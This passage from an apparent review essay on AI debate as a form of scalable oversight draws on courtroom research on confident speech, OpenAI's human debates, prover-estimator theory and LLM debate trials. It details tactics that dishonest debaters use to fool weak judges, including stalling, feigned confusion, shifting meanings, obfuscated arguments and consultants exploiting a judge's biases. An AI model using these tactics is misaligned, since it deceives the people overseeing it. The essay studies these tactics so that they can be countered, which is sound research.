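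Conley and colleagues also considered two ways to remove the difference in style, but tested neither. A trial judge could step in and question the witness. In extreme cases, the court might use an interpreter between people who speak very different versions of the same language.

### Does powerful speech change people's minds?

The finding that powerful speech makes a speaker look better has held up fairly well. Hosman and colleagues cite several studies in various settings that support it. In *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), speakers in a simulated trial seemed most authoritative and attractive when they used few hedges and hesitations, and these features also affected whether listeners thought the defendant guilty. At least one paper dissents. *"Powerful/Powerless" language in court* (2002) objects that people still cite the Duke programme widely,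 and questions its design and its claims about powerless speech.

Some features of the original speech style seem to matter more than others. *She was quite capable of asserting herself* (Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich, 2017) describes a 1984 study in which hesitations and tag questions (a statement with "isn't it?" on the end) ranked low as signals of social power, while intensifiers and very polite forms ranked fairly high. So a debater who often writes "definitely" may not seem less powerful for it.

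Evidence on persuasion is less consistent. When Hosman and colleagues reviewed it, one experiment had found no effect of powerful speech on people's attitudes and three had found some effect. One of the three found that hesitations made an expert less persuasive but did no harm to speakers with little or moderate expertise. In Hosman and colleagues' own parking-fee experiment, style had a small direct effect, and the quality of the arguments also had a direct effect.

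These effects matter for written debate only if they also occur in text. A 1998 experiment found that powerful language persuaded people who heard or watched a speaker but not people who read a transcript. *Language power and persuasion* (2005) found that powerful language made a pitch for a new electronic product more persuasive both on video and in print.

Readers who have time can reread a difficult passage, and this may protect them. Sparks and Areni (2008), in *Style Versus Substance*, tested the idea by giving 118 business students either five minutes or 20 seconds to read a testimonial of about 600 words for a computer scanner. They concluded that the role of style depends partly on how well people can process the details of a message. If an argument is too hard to follow, a weak judge might resemble the hurried readers even with unlimited time, though nobody in this experiment read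 anything that difficult.

Sparks and Areni describe earlier work in which powerless language led people to think more about the speaker and less about the arguments, and reduced the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. If that is right, an honest debater who hesitates looks less impressive and also gets less benefit from good evidence.

Credibility ratings can miss effects on decisions. Vinson and Johnson presented powerless testimony in a simulated student-government case, either aloud or in writing. People who heard the testimony gave significantly larger awards than people who read it, but their credibility ratings showed no similar difference. The Duke ratings might therefore understate or overstate how much style would affect a verdict.

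Several studies also suggest that a forceful manner helps some speakers and hurts others. In *Expertise in Your Midst*, low-status experts had more influence when they used powerless speech, and high-status experts when they used powerful speech. A published summary of *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) reports that expert witnesses seemed most credible when they were moderately confident.

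Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich make a similar argument about a real Canadian sexual assault trial. They compared passages in which the complainant and the accused described the same events. Half of the accused's utterances contained a hedge, a tag question or a self-correction, but only 9% of the complainant's did. The judge acquitted the accused. Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich argue that the complainant's firmness made her seem too assertive to be a victim. An appeal court later overturned the acquittal, partly because sexual stereotypes might have influenced it. The judge's prejudice makes it hard to say how much her way of speaking contributed. The Duke students, by contrast, were judging a passenger in a traffic accident, and probably had no strong ideas about how such a person ought to talk.

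### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Trusting confident people would be sensible if they were usually right. Psychologists used to doubt that confident eyewitnesses were. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) summed up earlier comparisons between witnesses by saying that "confidence does not reflect relative accuracy." Wixted and Wells (2017) consider confidence a better guide to accuracy, provided that the police run the line-up properly and record the witness's confidence at the first identification. By the time of the trial, her confidence may be worthless. If an officer tells a hesitant witness that she picked the right man, she will be surer the next time she is asked, and the jury will see only the later certainty. Training by debate could similarly inflate AI debaters' confidence if judges favour those who sound certain.

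In a debate, an opponent may be able to counter the effect of confident delivery by showing that the confident speaker is wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) examines how people judge speakers after learning of their errors. A speaker is well *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right. In one experiment, as described by the British Psychological Society, people judged two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. At first they found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, though only the confident one had been sure about it, and now they found the unconfident witness more credible.

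In further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses to an accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness people believed. The researchers argue that people treat confidence as a sign of being right when they have no other information, and stop doing so once they learn how well someone's confidence matches the facts.

If judges of AI debates reason in this way, confidence should help a dishonest debater more in consultancy, where nobody exposes its errors, than in debate. If a dishonest debater confidently makes ten claims and its opponent shows that one is false, the judge has a reason to doubt the other nine. Irving and colleagues wanted roughly this effect when they proposed that exposing a single misleading argument should be enough to win.

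But the witness experiments made this easier for people than a debate would, because the participants learned of the mistake as a fact. A debate judge hears about it from an opponent who wants to win, and the confident debater can deny it just as confidently. A judge who can't tell who is right about the error learns nothing about the debater's calibration and may fall back on judging by confidence.

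Some judges may also fail to use the information when they have it. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six considered how confident and how accurate an informant was, but only the adults trusted informants less when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A weak judge who resembled the children could accept a rebuttal and still trust the debater's next confident claim too much.

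Even a judge who reasons like the adults could penalize the honest debater. An honest debater who is rightly sure of its answer may make one careless mistake about a side issue and lose more credibility than a dishonest debater who hedged. Training with such a judge would give debaters a reason to hedge any claim an opponent could disprove and sound certain about the rest.

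## OpenAI's debates between people: evasion, repetition and control of the argument

In a written debate, a debater can keep a refutation from reaching the judge without interrupting anyone. A team at OpenAI saw this happen in the second half of 2019, in debates where people played the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe these debates in *Writeup*.

### Physics puzzles and a demanding target

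Barnes and colleagues wanted to know how someone who doesn't understand a subject can get honest answers from someone who does. If you pay a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, you encourage lazy and incorrect answers. They expected the same problem with an AI system that knew more physics than its judges, and hoped that rules that kept human experts honest would also work for AI.

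Most of the team's questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, while the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The team had also tried giving debaters a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but preferred physics because the concepts themselves would confuse the judge.

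At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters each, in any form they liked. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments or only one explanation, but the workers rushed. The team then brought in better judges, who could question the debaters. Extra time may help readers resist a persuasive style, as Sparks and Areni argued, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

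Barnes and colleagues therefore set a target that a small statistical advantage could not meet. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate, and participants should feel that the dishonest side was at a basic disadvantage.

### How dishonest debaters escaped

Irving and colleagues assumed that the honest debater could steer the debate towards a flaw in the other side's argument. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater often prevented this by ignoring a question, pretending to misunderstand it or complaining that it was too vague to answer. Judges found it hard to remember which objections a debater had dealt with. The debaters often repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words instead of narrowing the debate down to a disagreement.

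Barnes and colleagues give an example from a debate about floating ice. The honest debater has just secured a point of agreement and asks whether the water level will still stay the same when the ice melts if some parts froze denser than others, no matter how the density varies. The question is presumably a step towards the air bubble, an extreme case of uneven density. The answer is yes, because only the total weight matters. If the dishonest debater admits this, there may be little left to argue about.

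The dishonest debater replies by asking what "the density varying" means and whether the overall density stays constant. The debater ends the same message by asking a new question, why the honest debater gives the same answer for two icebergs of different densities. Barnes and colleagues say the dishonest debater was stalling and trying to take control of the debate.

A judge would have trouble seeing this, because asking for a definition looks careful. To recognise the request as a delay, the judge has to know that overall density makes no difference as long as the ice floats, and a judge who knew that wouldn't need the debate. The new question has a good answer, but the honest debater has to use part of the next 350 characters to give it and may never get back to the uneven ice.

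Some dishonest debaters gained control earlier, by choosing how to approach the problem. They broke it down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues thought judges did worse when the dishonest debater had built a compelling case and the honest one could only attack it than when the honest debater built the case.

Feigned confusion and repetition add nothing to a case, so if they win votes, the advantage comes from presentation. The choice of framework is harder to classify. A misleading framework is bad reasoning that an honest debater can expose by argument, but it may persuade partly because it is the first account the judge understands.

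In a podcast interview with Barnes about these debates, Filan (2021) suggested that a judge with better comprehension might see through the evasions. Barnes thought careful reading would not be enough. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so the team looked for rules that would use their knowledge.

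### Rules that make a debater answer

By the end of 2019, the team had replaced free text with a debate in rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. Each argument, including the statement it supports, has to fit into 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or contests every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
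4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters drop everything else. Barnes and colleagues call this step *recursion*.
5. When no contested objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

In one illustration, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater objects, and the next round is about the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The last round is about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one, which the judge can settle by counting.

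Because the debaters write at the same time, neither gets the first or last word, and both have to build a case as well as attack one. The character limit stops them from overwhelming the judge with text. A debater must either concede or contest an objection and can no longer ignore it. Conceding also lets an honest debater correct a careless mistake without risking the whole debate on it. The team hadn't decided who should choose the objection for the next round, so they let the dishonest debater choose as a severe test.

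The rules also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught lying should therefore lose, and the judge can accept whatever both sides agree on. This is easier than weighing two whole cases against each other. But the assumption could cause problems in training, because a model that lies a little less than before may gain nothing if the judge reliably rewards only perfect honesty.

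A year later, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* listed further tactics and remedies. One tactic was a written form of persistence. When the rules chose at random which debater would pick the next topic, the dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it was chosen, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. The remedy was to make debaters give up a little of their score to pick the topic. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater can do this several times, because it will reach a clear error and win the points back. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no error to find, so it only loses points.

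Some arguments use true claims to imply something misleading. To counter them, Barnes and Christiano included in every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can make that question the next topic and explain what is wrong with the misleading argument's framework.

Barnes and Christiano also dealt with one kind of overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. They proposed scoring the stated probabilities by a rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater loses about five times as much on the one claim in 50 that is false as it gains on the other 49 combined.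 The Duke witnesses could sound certain without penalty because nobody scored their certainty against the facts.

### Making a debater settle on one meaning

Once the debates narrowed to small claims, dishonest debaters found a new way to evade challenges. They could write something vague and decide later what it had meant, because it is hard to say exactly what you mean in 250 characters, particularly to a judge who doesn't know the subject.

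In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, one debater wrote that once the air escapes, "the iceberg sinks lower in the water", which increases its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) and makes the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is below the surface. But the air also took up room below the surface before it escaped, and the displacement of ice and air together doesn't change, so no water spills.

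The argument makes two claims, that the displacement increases and that an increase makes the water spill. The first is true only of the ice alone, and the second only of the ice and air together. The dishonest debater could therefore answer an attack on the first claim by saying they had meant the ice alone, and an attack on the second by saying they had meant the ice and air together. An honest debater can explain the trick, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably within the character limit. They also saw no point in penalising vagueness itself, because honest debaters are vague too.

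Their solution was *cross-examination*, which differs a good deal from the courtroom kind. The developers save a copy of a debater just after it writes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy what the statement meant, in up to 200 characters, and show the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about what has happened since, including which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient.

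The honest debater might ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the second part, since more ice below the surface doesn't mean more water pushed aside in total. If the copy says both, the honest debater attacks the first part, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The copy could answer at random, but the honest debater can ask about ten times and show the judge two answers that conflict. If the copy refused to answer, Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the refusal as evidence of bad faith. They were less sure of this case and thought that if anything defeated cross-examination, it would probably be some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

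This questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses none of the judge's ten minutes. Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory, because with perfect play it lets debate settle every problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

People can't be copied, so in the team's own debates, a debater surprised by an answer could instead go back to the point where the ambiguous statement first appeared and replay the debate from there. This worked only if both players acted in good faith, even though the debates were meant to test dishonesty. Barnes and colleagues also designed a version with teams of two, in which a partner who had left the room would return and answer in place of the copy, but they hadn't tried it. They also worried about how AI debaters would learn under the rule, because each would have a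 reason to stay consistent with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy.

### How much weight the observations can bear

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work, and described it as fiddling around to see what happened when people played the game strategically. The team ran debates, looked for failures, changed the rules and tried again. Its members and contractors did much of the debating and also decided which failures mattered and whether a new rule had helped.

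This method is better for discovering that a tactic exists than for measuring how much it matters. A single debate in which a dishonest debater avoids a decisive question shows that debaters can evade questions in a free-text format. But Barnes and colleagues never compared the same debate with and without repetition or a change of subject, so they can't say how many verdicts either tactic altered. They had picked puzzles that smart, attentive people often get wrong, so some judges might have chosen the wrong answer even if the dishonest debater had used none of these tactics. The team also changed several rules at once, which makes it hard to credit any improvement to a particular rule.

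Barnes and Christiano blamed some bad verdicts on inattentive online workers and began to screen judges. They accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This is a sensible way to select weak judges, who reason well but don't know the subject, though results from before and after the change aren't comparable.

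Even so, these debates resemble AI debate more closely than the Duke tapes do. The debaters wrote rather than spoke, they had equal roles, and the judge had to decide who was right about a question with a known answer. The tactics also require no special rhetorical skill. People found them by trying to win, so we should expect AI debaters to learn them in training too.

### Arguments too large for either debater to check

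The remedies work only if the honest debater knows where the opponent's mistake is. Barnes noticed the problem while arguing both sides of a puzzle about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction both would squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to seemingly prove that one pipe had the higher pressure. She was fairly sure the proof was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The honest side could still have offered the perpetual motion argument, but then the judge would have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which the rules were meant to make unnecessary.

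Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and give a general recipe for it. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend F, which is false. They pick a statement A that neither debater can judge better than a coin toss, and claim both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Neither debater knows which claim is false. The dishonest debater can defend each claim the same way, producing four claims, one of them false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible endings, and an honest debater who has to guess at each step has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false one.

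The judge sees a long argument that passes every check, and a debater who insists that it contains an error but can't say where. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments in these debates could be just as long and as dependent on every step. One that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The two sides' largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side on such claims, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

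Experts can't always avoid the problem by writing out their whole argument for the judge to check, because they often rely on concepts that a layperson lacks, and an explanation without those concepts can be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI. A calculation that is short for an AI system can be far too long to write out in steps that a person could judge.

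A debater can win by obfuscation without dominating the opponent. Even with unlimited time, a straight answer to every question and a fair-minded judge, the opponent may be unable to point to the mistake. The evidence for this is again informal. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, and they had no fix for the problem. When a reader asked whether they had shown other experts the arguments to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was that they hadn't done so systematically.

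### How far prover-estimator debate solves the problem

In the 2023 doubly-efficient debate, debaters avoid obfuscation by writing out the complete argument, which is often impractical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrowing process but drops the requirement that the opponent find the flaw.

One debater, the prover Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator Bob, only states how probable he thinks each claim is. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that claim down, and the process repeats until the claims are small enough for a human to judge. If Bob's estimates turn out to be wrong, or inconsistent with his earlier ones, Alice gains points when the error is in the direction she predicted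 and loses points when it is in the other direction. She also earns points at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice makes four claims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that her conclusion is almost certainly wrong and still give each claim a 75% chance of being true. Alice then has to dispute one of these probabilities. Suppose she says that 75% is too low for one of the claims, and the judge checks that claim at once. She gains 0.25 if it is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore defeat the argument without finding its flaw, as long as he states his uncertainty accurately.

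*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares such an argument to a program written as one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the program contains bugs without knowing where they are, and under the new rules that is enough to reject the argument.

An honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can cast a little doubt on each of her claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a reward only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the probability of getting the conclusion wrong is at most ρ × ε. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. Serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies would be needed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that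 must all be right, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about a thousand debates when ρ is 4 and a hundred thousand when it is 10. The method therefore handles long chains of reasoning worst, and these are the arguments where obfuscation does most harm. Alice loses if she has only an unstable argument for a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since Bob can still ensure that a dishonest Alice gets almost no reward from an unstable argument.

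Their proof also requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim herself and that Bob can draw on her abilities, as a copy of the same model could. The bound on Bob's computation rises exponentially with the number of claims per round, so that number has to be small. Because the guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, a judge can still get any particular debate wrong. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the present authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

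Barnes admired the mathematics in Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, but commented that the result shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as telling sound but fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and the new method rejects both. In her view, it doesn't solve the examples from her own debates. She allowed that more independent lines of evidence might have helped her honest debaters by making their arguments more stable. Irving agreed, and added that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too small, or otherwise too weak, to detect the problem.

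The theory can't establish whether AI systems would learn to play this game honestly. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes itself as the first study to train language models on the complete protocol. Guan and Hou designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions but, as their title indicates, still had trouble with the incentives.

Prover-estimator debate limits some of the tactics that troubled the OpenAI team. Bob answers in numbers, so he can't feign confusion or change the subject. But Alice still writes the claims and chooses which ones the judge sees. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. He suspected that Alice could exploit the bias through her choice of claims, and that Bob would lose whether he predicted the judge's error or stuck to the truth. Irving replied that such a systematic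 bias can make the method unsafe before the rules of the debate come into play, and called it "a big issue".

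## Trials with more persuasive debaters: when persuasion helps human judges

Judges in OpenAI's physics debates had little to check a doubtful claim against. Later researchers mostly gave the debaters a text to quote from. They took their questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension dataset with many questions about old science fiction stories. A judge who hasn't read the story can seldom guess the answer, but a debater who has read it can quote the passage that shows which answer is right.

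### Short debates that made no difference

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to each question. Writers had 500 characters, could attach up to three short passages from the story, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they defended. The judges were 194 online workers with 90 seconds to look at the story. They saw the story alone, the story with the selected passages, or the story with both the passages and the arguments. The passages improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further, and accuracy was highest when judges saw the passages without the arguments.

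These writers had no chance to answer each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers selected the better half of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each decision. With the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the passages, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. They abstained on the rest in both conditions. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the gap in errors disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

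Two people who checked a sample of the arguments rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. But the judges could skim the story themselves, so the arguments may have added little.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed several things at once. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could question the debaters and let the debate run for as many rounds as they liked. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team.

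Judges gave a probability for each answer and scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right one, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who put 95% on the right answer lost about 0.07 points, and one who put 95% on the wrong answer lost 4.3. The scoring gave judges a reason to admit doubt, and the penalty for extra rounds kept them from prolonging the debate until they had read most of the story.

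Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the calculation treats the sessions as independent although some shared a story or even a question. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to the consultancies' 4.0, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story.

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues took these results as evidence that debate gets better as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. The evidence is weak,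 because judge accuracy with GPT-4 didn't differ significantly from accuracy with people.

GPT-4 also repeated itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material had already been quoted, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges complained that they had trouble getting new quotations from it. The repetition looks more like a failure to find evidence than a tactic that worked.

Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, allowing more than one per debate. They blamed rhetoric and style in 8% of cases, and a judge's reliance on superficial behaviour in 13%. More often, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46%) or the judge had missed a clear argument (38%). In a quarter of cases, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either debater could reply.

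These percentages seem to describe only about 24 debates, so 8% is two debates. Style may also have mattered more often than the labels suggest, because judges who trust a debater for sounding sure may not realise it.

### Making a debater more persuasive by degrees

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters and varied how persuasive they were. Their main method was *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N arguments for its answer and another model, which hasn't read the story, estimates how strongly each would incline a judge towards that answer. The argument with the highest estimate goes into the debate. In the main test with human judges, N was 16. Khan and colleagues also had a model criticise drafts for the debater to revise, but this helped less. Neither method uses the correct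 answer, so both favour arguments that a judge is likely to approve of.

They measured persuasiveness with a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models. Opponents debated each question twice and swapped sides, so neither could benefit from always having the easier answer. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat a debater rated E₂ in this share of their debates:

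1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time, and a debater with a 200-point lead is expected to win 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately on defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and an AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

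In the main test with people, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. In a smaller experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy, so questioning may not explain why Michael and colleagues' debates worked better than the earlier ones.

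There is less evidence that accuracy rises with persuasiveness when the judges are human. Khan and colleagues also tested human judges on debates between copies of two weaker debaters. These judges were less accurate than those in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But the two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, produced very similar results despite a gap of 139 points, while only 62 points separated the better of them from the best GPT-4 debater, rated 141. Khan and colleagues suggest that people and AI judges differ in what persuades them. The steady rise in accuracy was found with AI judges, while the human results show only that the two weak debaters helped judges less than the strong ones did.

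### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

When a debater argues against a copy of itself, judge accuracy under the Elo formula depends only on how much higher the debater is rated when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones. A gap of 100 points gives an accuracy of 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. More persuasive debaters therefore help the judge only if they improve the case for the correct answer more than the case for the incorrect one.

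The honest debater probably improved more because the story contained better evidence for its answer. If one sentence in the story settles the question, a debater that writes 16 arguments is more likely to quote it in at least one of them. A dishonest debater can also write 16 arguments, but the story has no decisive sentence that supports its answer.

Several of Khan and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations than weaker ones, and made quotations up less often. An AI judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when the debaters could add their own arguments, and least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the correct debater had chosen its evidence poorly. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% relied mostly on quotations.

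In consultancy, an AI arguing for the wrong answer can quote whatever seems to support it and leave out the rest. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the main cause of error was that the judge couldn't get the consultant to reveal the key evidence. If a consultant presents no evidence against its own answer, the judge can't tell whether no such evidence exists or the consultant is hiding it.

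With an AI judge, best-of-N sampling helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones. Suppose it raises the success rate of correct consultants from 85% to 90%, and that of incorrect consultants from 40% to 60%. Both become more persuasive, but judge accuracy falls from 72.5% to 65%. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones. The same models took part in the debates, though, so this alone can't explain why judge accuracy rose there.

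Earlier training may also have made debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer. Using the most plausible wrong answer to each question made this less common, but the models may still have argued for it half-heartedly, a problem Irving and Askell had warned about.

### Quotations, word limits and turns

The rules of these trials prevented some of the ways a debater could dominate. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and marked exact matches as verified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out.

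An accurate quotation can mislead. One question in Parrish and colleagues' trial with counter-arguments asked about an alien ship's main concern. The writer arguing for the wrong answer correctly quoted the ship as saying that its masters would be displeased if its passengers arrived damaged, and concluded that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters. A program that checks quotations would not flag this argument, so the judge has to rely on the opponent to expose the unsupported conclusion.

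As in OpenAI's debates, each turn had a length limit. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations, and Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words. In both trials, consultants got twice as much space, so that judges could read about as much per round as in a debate. Khan and colleagues set their limit because AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Human judges seemed less swayed by length. When Khan and colleagues gave them debates with either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words per argument, their accuracy stayed within the 86% to 92% range found with other GPT-4 debaters. But both sides always had the same limit, so no judge had to compare a long argument with a short one.

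Debaters could not interrupt each other because their turns were fixed. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote at the same time in every round, so neither could see the other's new argument before writing its own. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the debaters took turns after their opening statements, but the judge saw neither new speech until both were ready. This hid how long each debater had taken. Otherwise, a judge might have noticed that dishonest debaters were often slower.

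These trials guaranteed each debater a turn but had no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that a debater must concede or contest every objection, so a debater could leave a question unanswered. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct debater hadn't responded adequately to its opponent, even though it had nothing to gain by failing to engage.

### Training debaters to win

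Best-of-N sampling can only choose among arguments that a model already writes. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the model itself. They showed a small model, Llama 3 8B, transcripts of earlier debates. Copies of it then debated each other over two rounds. At each turn, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches. Each speech's score was an AI judge's confidence in the model's answer at the end of the debate.

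Training raised the probability of the speech that left the judge more confident, and raised it more when the gap in confidence was larger. If one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other 60%, the training target was to prefer the first about 67% of the time. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts from the two previous trials.

Training raised the debater's expected win rate against an average version of itself from 31% to 67%, based on ratings from a tournament between versions. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small but highly statistically significant improvement, and debate training had not used the correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues didn't test whether the trained debaters also helped people.

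After training, the debater used 96% more quoted words. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge became worse sources of evidence. They used 70% fewer quotations, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in the final version's second speech was repeated from its opening speech. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with a different AI judge (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit one judge's weaknesses.

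Consultancy training seems to have rewarded something like presentational dominance, because the consultants became more convincing while offering less new evidence. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent discourages this, since an unsupported claim looks worse next to one backed by evidence. They also note that if an easy tactic such as repetition works equally well for true and false claims, rewarding it shouldn't make judges more accurate.

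Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work mainly because each side could refute the other. Arnesen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by having the judge read the two sides in different ways:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
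| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the case for both answers, even when neither side had read the other's. The judge was as accurate after one round of debate, before anyone could reply, as after two. Either these debaters were bad at refutation or the judge made little use of it. The result resembles Parrish and colleagues' finding that people benefited from selected passages but not from the arguments around them. It also means an evasive debater would have gained little in these debates, because the judge wasn't giving much weight to replies.

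### Judges who already have an opinion

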